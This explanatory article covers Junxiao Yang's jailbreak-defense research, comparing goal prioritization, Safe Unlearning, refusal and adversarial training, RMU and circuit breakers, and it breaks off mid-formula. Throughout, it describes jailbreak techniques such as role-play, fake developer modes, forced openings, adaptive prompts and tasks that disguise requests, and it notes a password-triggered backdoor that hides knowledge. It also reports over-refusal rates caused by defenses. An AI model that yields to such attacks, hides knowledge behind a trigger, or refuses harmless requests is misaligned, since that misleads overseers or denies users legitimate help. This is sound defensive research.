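# Junxiao Yang's jailbreak defenses and the debate over refusal training and knowledge removal

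## Who Junxiao Yang is, and two ways to stop harmful answers

Junxiao Yang is a language-model safety researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the joint first author, with Zhexin Zhang, of two papers on defending chatbots against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a safety-trained model to give an answer it would normally refuse. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) prompted or trained models to rank safety above helpfulness when the two conflict. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied training that makes a model very unlikely to produce harmful text whatever the prompt. That paper was originally titled *Safe Unlearning*, after the training method it introduced.

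Yang began a computer science degree at Tsinghua in September 2021, so the goal prioritization paper appeared in Yang's third undergraduate year. In 2025 Yang was a research intern at A*STAR, Singapore's public research agency, and was due to start a PhD that autumn under Minlie Huang, the corresponding author on both defense papers. *LASA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists Yang's affiliation as Tsinghua's Conversational AI (CoAI) group. This is consistent with the PhD plan but doesn't confirm it.

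Most of Yang's other work is also about safety. Yang's dblp listing for 2025 includes AISafetyLab, a framework for testing and improving model safety, and a paper at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, about why a jailbreak found on one model often fails on another. It also includes two studies of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. One is about their safety, and the other, BARREL, is about their factual reliability. LASA, a paper on safety across languages, followed at ACL in July 2026. Yang's views are recorded in jointly written papers rather than in essays or talks. Zhang and Yang share equal credit for both defenses, so the claims below are the group's.

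### Refusal training and the reworded request

The usual way to make a model safe is refusal training. Developers fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a chosen set of examples, until it declines harmful requests. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, here mostly refusals. The SFT that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 minimizes a sum of two terms:

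loss = α × [−log P(refusal | harmful request)] + [−log P(helpful answer | harmless request)]

Lowering the first term makes the model more likely to refuse a harmful request. Lowering the second keeps it useful on ordinary requests, and α sets the balance between the two. The formula doesn't include the harmful answer, so the model learns when to refuse, but the training doesn't deliberately change what it knows about picking locks or forging documents.

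If a defense depends on the model recognizing a harmful request, an attacker can reword the request until the model no longer recognizes it as harmful. Role-play, claims of special privileges and scrambled spelling have all worked at times.

The group has explained this weakness in two slightly different ways. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues attributed it to a conflict between two goals, being helpful and being safe. A fine-tuned model has learned both, but ordinary training doesn't establish which takes priority. The model refuses a plain request for how to sneak into a cinema without paying because it has seen many similar questions in training. A long, strange prompt resembles nothing in its training, so the model may follow the instructions instead of refusing.

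The 2024 explanation is that the model fails to recognize a harmful question inside a jailbreak prompt. Zhang and colleagues plotted a model's internal states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading a text, for harmful questions with and without jailbreak prompts. The plain questions sat close together. Adding a jailbreak prompt moved them into new clusters, some distance from anything the model had learned to refuse. Such plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. The two accounts are compatible but suggest different repairs, either teaching the model a priority that also holds for unfamiliar prompts or making the defense rely less on the request.

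The standard measure of how well refusal training works is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that get an answer judged unsafe when the model is under attack. For the 2024 paper, the group fine-tuned two small open models on refusals to 100 harmful questions, mixed with 1,000 harmless dialogues. The training data included no jailbreak prompts. They then attacked the models with 100 different harmful questions. Both sets of harmful questions came from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The table gives the ASR in percent on the unseen questions, before and after SFT.

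| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no jailbreak | 25 → 17 | 67 → 34 |
| Ten hand-written jailbreak prompts | 67.8 → 54.3 | 74.2 → 27.3 |
| Prompts optimized by computer (GCG) | 73 → 68 | 87 → 84 |
| Harmful opening words forced on the answer | 87 → 88 | 92 → 85 |

SFT helped, and on Mistral it cut the success rate of the hand-written prompts by well over half, but it did almost nothing against the last two attacks. The test is hard for refusal training, though, because a hundred refusals is very little data. A developer who included jailbreak prompts among the examples would probably do better. The "before" models had also been fine-tuned further on harmless dialogues, which can itself weaken a model's safety, so the 25% figure doesn't apply to Llama-3.1 as released.

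Every ASR figure from these papers depends on the choice of attacks and questions, and on the judge. The 2023 paper crossed 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 questions picked because they had succeeded most often in earlier work. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier with about 96% accuracy as the judge in 2023, and a different one with a reported accuracy of about 94.5% in 2024. An ASR of 5% in one paper is therefore not equivalent to 5% in the other. The difference between 1% and 4% also means little when the judge is wrong about one time in eighteen and each percentage point is a single question.

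Testing models in different languages shows the recognition problem more clearly, since translating a question is hardly a trick. Yang and colleagues gave models safety training in English, Chinese and Korean only, then tested them in ten languages. With SFT, the ASR of Qwen2.5-7B on one benchmark fell to 0% in English but only from 56% to 51% in Swahili. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 13% to 1% in English and from 46% to 38% in Swahili. The models' poor Swahili partly explains this, because their ability to tell harmful questions from harmless ones rose with their general competence in the language, but a model that can give a harmful answer to a Swahili question has understood much of it.

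LASA's fix still works on the request side. One of the network's middle layers produces similar internal states for the same question in different languages. Yang and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect harmfulness from that layer, then trained the model to answer using the classifier's signal. The attack success rate in Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B dropped to 13%, even though the training data contained no Swahili. So refusals can generalize much further when they depend on a request's meaning rather than its wording. Yang's later work is some evidence against dismissing request-side defenses, although 13% is still a lot of harmful answers.

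A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the tendency to decline harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer. The 2024 paper used 250 such questions from a test set called XSTest, which Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) also use in *JPU* to test a later defense from outside the group. SFT raised over-refusal from 4.0% to 4.4% on Llama-3.1 and from 2.8% to 5.6% on Mistral. A stronger defense can raise it much more, so an ASR is hard to interpret without an over-refusal rate.

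### Training against the answer

The rival idea is to target the harmful answers instead of the prompts. There are endless ways to ask how to make a bomb, but the answers are much alike because they draw on the same facts and steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a defender should train the model not to produce those answers. This is a form of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge or behavior that a model has already learned. Safe Unlearning does this by adding a term to the SFT loss that directly penalizes the harmful answer.

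The strength of the asymmetry depends on the request. It holds well for a pipe bomb, where the steps are fairly well defined, but much less well for a propaganda article, since there are countless ways to make up false claims and no compact body of facts to train against. The group's term "harmful knowledge" covers both cases. They define it as all the information needed to create a harmful response, and a racist joke counts. This is looser than the everyday sense of knowledge, so "unlearning harmful knowledge" can sound more like forgetting facts than it is.

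To check whether harmful answers have really become improbable, the group measured perplexity, which expresses how improbable a model finds a given text. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token given everything before it. For a text of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T] )

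Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean the text is less probable under the model.

The texts were harmful answers to the unseen questions, written by a version of Llama with its safety training removed. Before any defense, Llama-3.1 had a perplexity of 1.71 on them, so it typically assigned each token a probability of 1/1.71, or about 0.58. After SFT, the perplexity was 1.74, or a probability of about 0.57 per token. After Safe Unlearning, it was 589,000, or a probability of about 0.0000017 per token.

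After SFT, the perplexity of harmful answers rose only from 1.80 to 1.82, even on the hundred questions that the model had learned to refuse. A likely reason is that refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins. In a 200-token harmful answer, making a single opening token about thirty times less likely and leaving the rest unchanged would raise perplexity from 1.71 to 1.74. The model would still be likely to continue the harmful answer once it got past that token. The last row of the table is consistent with this explanation, since the refusal-trained Llama was as compliant as the untrained one once the attack supplied the opening words.

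Perplexity has limitations too. Because it is an average, a few tokens with extremely low probabilities can make it very high even when the probabilities of the others hardly change. It also measures only one wording of a set of instructions. A model that assigns a very low probability to that wording could still give the same information in other words, which is why the group reports ASR alongside perplexity.

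### Two attackers, and two meanings of forgetting

So far the attacker has only been someone who writes prompts, as most users of a commercial chatbot do. Another kind of attacker has the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make it up, and can fine-tune them as the developer did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, including people with bad intentions. Chinese developers have promoted such models partly by arguing that the same access lets cybersecurity teams inspect and modify them, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

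The distinction between these attackers is not completely sharp. Some of the strongest jailbreak prompts come from a computer search that needs the model's weights, and a prompt found on an open model sometimes works on a closed one. But the search only produces a prompt and doesn't change the model under attack. None of the attacks in the main experiments of the 2024 paper change the model either, including the one that forces the opening words. Those results are therefore evidence about attackers who work through the model's input and output, but very weak evidence about attackers who can retrain it.

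A model can stop giving an answer for two reasons. Its knowledge may be suppressed, so that it is still in the weights but the model does not express it, or the knowledge may be removed from the weights. The literature often does not distinguish between the two. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, describe unlearning as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" kinds of knowledge, which includes both. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that unlearning "directly removes harmful knowledge from the model".

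ASR and perplexity can't show whether Safe Unlearning removes harmful knowledge or trains the model not to write it, because both measure only what the model is likely to write. In one of the group's own examples, Safe Unlearning cut the probability of a stock opening like "Here are some steps" from 0.354 to about 2 in 100 billion when the question was about starting an illegal brothel. When the question was about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of a similar opening only fell from 0.934 to 0.928. The model can clearly still begin a list, but it has learned not to in response to the brothel question. A huge rise in perplexity on the harmful details that follow could likewise mean that it has learned not to write them, even though it retains the information.

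A better test is to try to get the knowledge back. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes starting with a set of facts the model is supposed to have lost, chosen so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. The tester fine-tunes the model on some of these facts, then asks about the others. The fine-tuning gets the model to try to answer but includes none of the held-back facts, so if the model gets them right, they were still in its weights. Relearning attacks exploit the same weakness for harmful purposes, using brief fine-tuning to recover knowledge the model had supposedly lost.

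The same post points out a gap in the test. A model could be trained to hide hazardous information on most prompts but reveal it in response to a secret password. If fine-tuning without the password could not bring the information out, the model would pass the test while still containing it. The post treats this as a worry for the future because, in its view, no current method could withstand an attacker with full access to the weights and decent resources.

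Suppression might be enough for a company that keeps its weights private, provided it holds up against every prompt users try. Once the weights are public, its protection depends on how hard it is to undo. Unlearning then has a clear advantage over refusal training only if it comes closer to removing knowledge than suppressing it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) question whether the two approaches are fundamentally different.

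## Goal prioritization and adversarial training

Goal prioritization tries to make a model's refusals harder to bypass without removing its knowledge. Zhang and colleagues based it on their hypothesis that ordinary training does not rank helpfulness and safety. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) notes that Wei and colleagues had already named competing objectives as a root cause of jailbreaks earlier in 2023. The CoAI group added the remedy of stating the ranking explicitly, either in the prompt or in the training data.

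### The prompt version

The prompt version doesn't need access to the model's weights, so it also works on models that a company offers only as a service. It places the user's question inside a longer text that begins with an instruction to "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal". Two worked examples follow. In one, a user asks how to get good grades and gets a full answer. In the other, a user asks how to handle a bomb threat, then tells the model to forget that and explain how to make a bomb, and the model refuses. In both, the model first writes a sentence or two of "internal thoughts" about whether the request is safe. The prompt includes an instruction to do the same for the real question, and a developer can hide these thoughts from users.

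The test combines each of 50 jailbreak prompts with each of 20 questions, making 1,000 attacks per model. Thirty-nine of the prompts use ordinary language, with tactics such as role-play, fake developer modes and rules about how the answer must begin. The other 11 use computer-optimized strings, scrambled or encoded text, or a mixture. The main comparison is with Self-Reminder, an earlier defense that surrounds the question with instructions not to produce harmful content but doesn't specify which goal comes first. The table gives the ASR in percent.

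| Model | No defense | Self-Reminder | Goal prioritization prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8 | 43.7 | 35.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 64.5 | 51.6 | 20.8 |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2 | 56.3 | 19.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 66.4 | 28.1 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 48.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

The prompt helps capable models far more than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that although stronger models are better at following complicated attack instructions, they are also better at following the defense. Vicuna-7B benefited the least, and its performance on ordinary questions also dropped the most. On one set of these questions, its win rate against a reference model fell from 72.5% to 50.0%.

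Over-refusal rose too. On XSTest's harmless but alarming-sounding questions, the average refusal rate across seven models went from 23.9% to 36.3%, although Self-Reminder raised it to 51.4%. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) class the CoAI prompt as a safety reminder and describe over-refusal as a typical side effect. They found that such reminders generally make a model more inclined to refuse everything, without necessarily making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Their experiments mostly used LLaVA-1.5, a model that also reads images, so the finding may not carry over fully to text-only chatbots.

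It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the ranking itself. The attack success rate on ChatGPT rose from 3.6% to 10.8% without the worked examples and to 10.5% without the internal thoughts. None of the reported ablations removes only the priority instruction, which is the comparison needed to test the hypothesis. Self-Reminder is a poor substitute for that comparison because it has neither the examples nor the thoughts.

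### Training on both instructions

The training version of goal prioritization comes closer to isolating the effect of ranking safety above helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues combined 500 harmful instructions with known jailbreak prompts and put each result into the training data twice, once with a "safety first" instruction and a refusal, and once with a "helpfulness first" instruction and a harmful answer generated with Vicuna-13B. They also included 10,000 harmless questions, each with a helpful answer and one of the two instructions chosen at random. If every example had the "safety first" instruction, the model could learn to ignore it, since it would never change the answer.

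The training minimizes

L = −(1/|D₁|) Σ log P(yₕ, tₕ | x, gₕ) − (1/|D₁|) Σ log P(yₛ, tₛ | x, gₛ) − (1/|D₂|) Σ log P(y, t | x′, g)

Here x is a harmful question from the set D₁ and x′ a harmless one from D₂. The instruction to put helpfulness first is gₕ, the instruction to put safety first is gₛ, and g is either of them. Each y is an answer and each t the internal thoughts that precede it. The first term makes the harmful answer yₕ more likely under gₕ, the second makes the refusal yₛ more likely under gₛ, and the third preserves normal answers. Once the model is in use, the developer adds gₛ to every question.

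The first term conflicts with unlearning. Safe Unlearning penalizes the harmful answer, while goal prioritization trains the model to produce it whenever a particular instruction is present. That might be acceptable if a company controls the instruction. If the weights are public, anyone could supply that instruction and would probably get harmful answers without any fine-tuning.

On Llama2-13B, the method cut the ASR to 6.6%, compared with 20.3% for ordinary refusal training on the same kind of jailbreak prompts and 71.0% for a model trained only on harmless questions. General performance barely changed. When the group trained on plain harmful instructions with no jailbreak prompts, the ASR was 34.0%, compared with 56.8% for refusal training. The method thus generalized better than refusal training to jailbreaks absent from the training data, but about a third of the attacks still worked.

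The ablations suggest that the internal thoughts matter more than the ranking of goals. Removing the thoughts raised the ASR on Llama2-13B from 6.6% to 14.4%. Removing the harmful answers, which left no contrast between the two instructions on harmful questions, raised it only to 8.0%. That increase is 14 answers in 1,000, scored by a judge that is wrong about 4% of the time. The ranking probably has some effect, since 14.4% is still better than the 20.3% for refusal training, but the results are stronger evidence for a short check before answering than for the paper's account of why jailbreaks work. They also suggest that a developer who plans to release the weights should leave the harmful answers out of the training data.

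The attacks in the training data were mainly role-play and fake privileges, and the thoughts mattered most against attacks unlike these. Prompts that restrict the form of the answer or disguise the question as something harmless succeeded against the trained Llama2-13B 13.1% of the time with thoughts and 48.8% without. For computer-optimized prompts, the rates were 6.3% and 32.5%.

### Attacks that adapt to the defense

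All of these figures come from a fixed list of prompts that nobody had tuned against goal prioritization. The group also ran one adaptive test, in which the attacker knows about the defense and tries to get around it. They wrote four prompts by hand, including one that apologizes for an "oversight" and tells the model to put the user's questions first. In this test, ChatGPT's ASR rose from 3.6% to 7.8%.

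This is a very weak test. Its four prompts are a tiny sample of possible attacks, the defense's own designers wrote them, and no one revised them after seeing what failed. The test also covered only the prompt version on ChatGPT. The trained model gives attackers a more obvious target, because they could try to slip the "helpfulness first" instruction into the question.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses using automated loops that propose a prompt, score the defended model's response and use the score to write a better prompt. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defenses, but under these stronger attacks the rates for most exceeded 90%.

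Goal prioritization wasn't among the 12 defenses tested. The most similar one was RPO, which uses a computer search to find defensive text to add to the prompt. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to write jailbreaks beat RPO on 98% of HarmBench requests. One of the winning prompts used an ordinary fictional framing, asking for a scientist's notes for a spy thriller. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without prompt defenses. The internal thoughts might make goal prioritization harder to break than RPO, but its 7.8% result on four fixed prompts is no evidence that it would withstand this kind of attack.

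Training on a fixed set of attacks did no better. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model fine-tuned to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, succeeded 2% of the time on a standard test but 96% of the time when Nasr and colleagues tested it. That is a bad sign for the trained version of goal prioritization, which learned from only 55 jailbreak prompts. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and plenty of feedback, so their results show what a determined attacker can achieve rather than how often ordinary users succeed. Still, *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims, and the 2023 results don't meet that standard.

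### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the main rival to goal prioritization within refusal training. Instead of telling the model how to handle unfamiliar attacks, it keeps generating new ones during training. Each round has an inner step and an outer step:

inner step: choose the attack δ that minimizes −log P(harmful answer | x, δ)

outer step: change the weights θ to minimize −log P(refusal | x, δ)

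The inner step finds the change δ that makes the current model most likely to comply with the harmful request x. The outer step trains the model to refuse despite that change, so the next search runs against a slightly more robust model. Nasr and colleagues draw on a decade of work on image classifiers to argue that only this kind of search inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack that the search covers.

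R2D2, from *HarmBench* (2024), applied the idea to prompts. It searches for attacks with GCG, which changes a string of text piece by piece until the model becomes likely to begin a compliant answer. Finding one GCG prompt takes about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 partly optimized prompts. In each round it improves eight of them for five steps, then updates the model. The update rewards a refusal and penalizes the compliant text with the term −log(1 − P(target text | attack)). Because of this penalty, R2D2 is not pure refusal training and loosely resembles Safe Unlearning.

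The resulting model had a 5.9% ASR under GCG, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, the standard safety-trained model of the time. As one would expect from the image-classifier work, the gains were smaller on attacks that don't resemble GCG. One of these is PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in plain English after seeing the target's replies.

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's internal states instead of the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), δ is a small shift in those states while the model reads the prompt, applied at four layers and capped in size. Searching for this shift takes much less computation than searching for a prompt, because a program can adjust continuous numbers smoothly but has to swap words one at a time.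 Researchers also hope that one internal shift can stand in for many differently worded prompts. On Llama2-7B, the method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

On Llama-3-8B, forcing the opening words of a harmful answer worked 48.8% of the time on the released model, 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training. The PAIR attack's success rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, with a small loss of general knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues still found working jailbreaks by hand, so the training evidently doesn't cover every internal shift that a prompt can cause.

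Nasr and colleagues tested neither R2D2 nor latent adversarial training, so their results don't settle how well searching for attacks during training carries over to chatbots. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent adversarial training even more efficient, but it tests the method only on models that classify text and leaves open-ended answers to future work.

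### Reasoning before answering

Later work has developed both parts of goal prioritization, the ranking and the thoughts. *Goal-Conditioned DPO* (Maeng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps a ranking but applies it to the sources of instructions. It trains a model to put the developer's system prompt above the user's prompt, using direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In principle, this prevents a user from changing the model's priorities by announcing new ones, because the announcement comes from the lower-ranked source. The average ASR on Vicuna-7B dropped from 67.1% to 5.0%. The attacks differ from those in the CoAI paper, but the result suggests that a small model that can't reliably follow a priority prompt can still learn a priority through training.

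In *Reasoning-to-Defend*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the thoughts instead. They trained ordinary chatbots to imitate the written reasoning of a DeepSeek-R1 model and to end each step with a marker that labels it safe, unsafe or in need of rethinking. An extra loss term, −log σ(log P(correct marker) − log P(opposite marker)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, raises the probability of the correct marker relative to the opposite one. PAIR's success rate fell from 52% to 1% on Llama-3-8B, and GCG's from 90% to 0% on Qwen2.5-14B. But both were transferred attacks, built against other models. The GCG part of the test was also easy, since a simple filter that rejects improbable-looking text held the same prompts to a success rate of 4% or less on every model.

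The CoAI group returned to the question with models that already reason at length. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, which Yang co-authored, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) first trained smaller reasoning models on safe answers from DeepSeek-R1. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered PAIR's success rate only from 66% to 54%. The reasoning in the training examples often rejected the harmful part of a request but wavered over how the request was framed, for instance over whether to adopt the persona that a jailbreak asked for. A safety filter didn't catch this wavering because nothing in the text was harmful. When the group removed all the other risky patterns, the attack success rate was still 45%. Removing the wavering as well lowered it to 21%.

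They then compared several kinds of reasoning. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over plain questions, persuasive rewordings and PAIR.

| Safety training data | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 |
| Long reasoning, as DeepSeek-R1 writes it | 38.0 | 36.0 | 58.0 | 31.3 |
| Long reasoning, improved instructions | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
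| Short reasoning | 7.3 | 6.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Template with eight harm categories | 4.0 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Refusal with no reasoning | 63.3 | 34.7 | 1.3 | 26.7 |

Short or template reasoning was about as safe as long reasoning. Each figure comes from 50 questions under three conditions, so differences of a few points mean little. In the last row, refusals without reasoning did not help the smallest model. They gave Qwen3-14B the lowest ASR in the table, but its score on a programming test fell from 63.9% to 25.9%. Overall, the results fit the 2023 ablation. A model seems to benefit from checking a request before it answers, and a sentence or two may be enough. Because PAIR adapts to the target's replies, it is a better test than a fixed list of prompts, though still much milder than the attacks of Nasr and colleagues.

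Larger reasoning models have also resisted jailbreaks, though not consistently. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, all well behind the current frontier. The average attack success rate was 16.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and 23.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 59.2% for GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to reasoning about safety and heavier testing before release, but this is a hypothesis, since companies change many things between models. Qwen3-235B, from a family that can also reason before answering, averaged 61.8%.

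ReNeLLM, an attack that hides a harmful request inside an apparently innocent task such as writing code, worked 68.5% of the time on o1-mini and 79.5% of the time on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though these were among the more resistant models. Prioritizing safety over helpfulness doesn't help much against this attack, because the two goals don't appear to conflict if the model processes the request as an ordinary programming exercise.

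## Safe Unlearning, RMU and circuit breakers compared

Goal prioritization leaves a model's ability to write harmful answers intact. Safe Unlearning, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) and circuit breakers all try to disable that ability by training on harmful answers. Safe Unlearning changes the probability of the answer's words, while RMU and circuit breakers change the model's internal states.

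### The Safe Unlearning loss

Zhang and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

loss = α × L₁ + γ × L₂ + L₃

L₁ = −log σ( −β × log [ P(harmful answer | harmful request) / P₀(harmful answer | harmful request) ] )

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under the original model. σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the developer chooses the settings α, β and γ. L₂ and L₃ are the two terms of the SFT loss. L₂ teaches refusals, and L₃ preserves normal answers. Both were necessary. Models trained without L₂ answered harmful questions with strings like "useruseruser", and removing L₃ lowered Llama-3.1's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 6.78 to 3.23.

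L₁ comes from negative preference optimization (NPO), a method from a different research group. The simplest way to unlearn a text is gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse and makes the text less probable at every step. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent keeps pushing against a text just as hard once the text is improbable. The weights therefore keep moving until the model writes gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

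NPO adds a brake. If r is the ratio P/P₀, then L₁ equals log(1 + r^β), and for β = 1 its gradient is

gradient of L₁ = [ r / (1 + r) ] × gradient of log P(harmful answer | harmful request)

Under gradient ascent, the weight in square brackets would always be 1. Here it starts at 0.5, because r = 1 before training. Once the answer is a thousand times less probable, r = 0.001 and the weight is about 0.001. Answers the model has already unlearned therefore barely affect further training, which slows before it wrecks the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 invented authors, NPO gave reasonable results even when forgetting half the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth.

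The setting β controls how soon the brake takes hold, and in the CoAI experiments the brake must have taken hold much later than in this example. The ratio r applies to a whole answer, so a thousandfold drop spread over 200 tokens lowers each token's probability by only about 3%. That would raise Llama-3.1's perplexity on the training answers from 1.80 to about 1.86, whereas the perplexity after Safe Unlearning was 1.73 million. The paper doesn't list β among its training settings, but a small value would explain at least part of the gap, since NPO approaches plain gradient ascent as β goes to zero.

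### Changing internal states

RMU appeared in 2024 in the same paper as WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its loss has one term for harmful text and one for harmless text:

harmful text: ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

harmless text: ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the internal state for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the original model's state for the same token. The vector u points in a random direction, and c sets its length. Training pulls the states for harmful text toward a single meaningless point and keeps the states for harmless text where they were. The later layers then have little usable information about the harmful text, and the loss does not specify what the model should write instead.

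WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that serve as a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons or attacking computers. After successful unlearning, a model should do little better than guess on these questions while keeping its scores on general tests. WMDP measures whether a model can pick out a correct fact, while ASR measures whether it complies with a request, so a chatbot could refuse every dangerous request and still score well on WMDP. Zhang and colleagues trained RMU on answers to HarmBench questions and judged it by ASR, so their comparison tests RMU on a different task from the one it was built for.

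Circuit breakers, also from 2024, use a similar term for harmless text but a looser one for harmful answers:

harmful answer: ReLU( cos( h₀(y), h(y) ) )

The cosine is 1 when the old and new states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). ReLU turns negative values into zero, so the penalty vanishes once the states are orthogonal. RMU moves harmful states toward a fixed target, while a circuit breaker only moves them away from their original direction. Generation usually breaks down as a result. Given one jailbreak prompt, Llama-3.1 with circuit breakers produced a long run of "TOCAW TOCAW", while the Safe Unlearning version apologized and refused. Both outputs count as safe under ASR, although a user would probably find the refusal more helpful.

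### From a new method to a new effect

The group's account of its contribution changed considerably in ten months. The July 2024 version, *Safe Unlearning*, presented the method as a "surprisingly effective and generalizable solution". Training on 20 harmful questions without any jailbreak prompts cut Vicuna-7B's attack success rate on new questions from 82.6% to 7.7%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it only to 66.6%, according to the *Safe Unlearning* code repository. Llama2-7B-Chat, which was safety-trained on about 100,000 examples, had a rate of 21.9% even with a safety instruction in its prompt.

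Those figures are impressive, but drawing the training questions from one public collection and the 317 new ones from two others doesn't guarantee that their topics differed. The May 2025 version switched to HarmBench, whose designers took care to make the questions distinct. It also added RMU and circuit breakers to the comparison. By then, Zhang and colleagues had retitled the paper and made the ripple effect its main finding. They describe Safe Unlearning as a light extension of NPO that "should not be considered a primary contribution of this work". That is fair, since L₁ is NPO's loss up to a constant factor and the other two terms are standard.

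NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, lists the paper by Zhang and colleagues for 2025. It lists workshop papers in the same format, so the entry doesn't show whether the main conference or a workshop accepted the paper.

### The 2025 comparison

The earlier SFT results came from 100 HarmBench training questions and 100 unseen ones. The table adds results for the other methods and for PAIR. It gives the ASR on the unseen questions and over-refusal on the 250 XSTest questions, both in percent. DPO is direct preference optimization.

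| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: hand-written | PAIR | Over-refusal | Mistral-7B: hand-written | PAIR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 67.8 | 80 | 4.0 | 74.2 | 73 | 2.8 |
| SFT | 54.3 | 69 | 4.4 | 27.3 | 65 | 5.6 |
| DPO, large β | 24.1 | 48 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 41 | 17.6 |
| DPO, small β | 0.2 | 14 | 35.6 | 0.4 | 25 | 24.4 |
| RMU | 0.5 | 9 | 11.6 | 14.6 | 52 | 2.0 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 7 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 19 | 10.0 |
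| Safe Unlearning | 0.8 | 15 | 29.6 | 1.7 | 26 | 7.2 |

Training against harmful answers clearly works better than SFT in these tests, including on larger models. On Qwen2.5-32B, GCG prompts succeeded 62% of the time after SFT and 1% after Safe Unlearning.

None of the unlearning methods is best overall. Safe Unlearning does better than circuit breakers against the hand-written prompts on both models, but circuit breakers do better against PAIR. The PAIR difference on Llama is only eight questions out of 100, scored by an imperfect judge, so it is suggestive at best. The over-refusal difference on Llama is much too large to be noise, since the Safe Unlearning model declined 74 of the 250 harmless questions and the circuit-breaker model declined 13. On Mistral, the Safe Unlearning model declined fewer, 18 against 25. On these numbers, circuit breakers look like the better defense for Llama-3.1.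 *JPU* later introduced a defense that also outperformed Safe Unlearning on nearly all the attacks tested in that paper.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low ASR depends on unlearning the harmful answers thoroughly, as measured by perplexity. This holds at the extremes but not in every case. On Mistral, RMU raised the perplexity of harmful answers to 4,580 and large-β DPO raised it only to 39.9, yet DPO had the lower ASR on both attacks in the table. RMU's results also vary so much between the two models that its settings may have suited Llama better.

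The DPO rows are awkward for anyone who wants a clean division between refusal training and unlearning. The DPO loss for a pair of answers is

−log σ( β × log [ P(refusal) / P₀(refusal) ] − β × log [ P(harmful answer) / P₀(harmful answer) ] )

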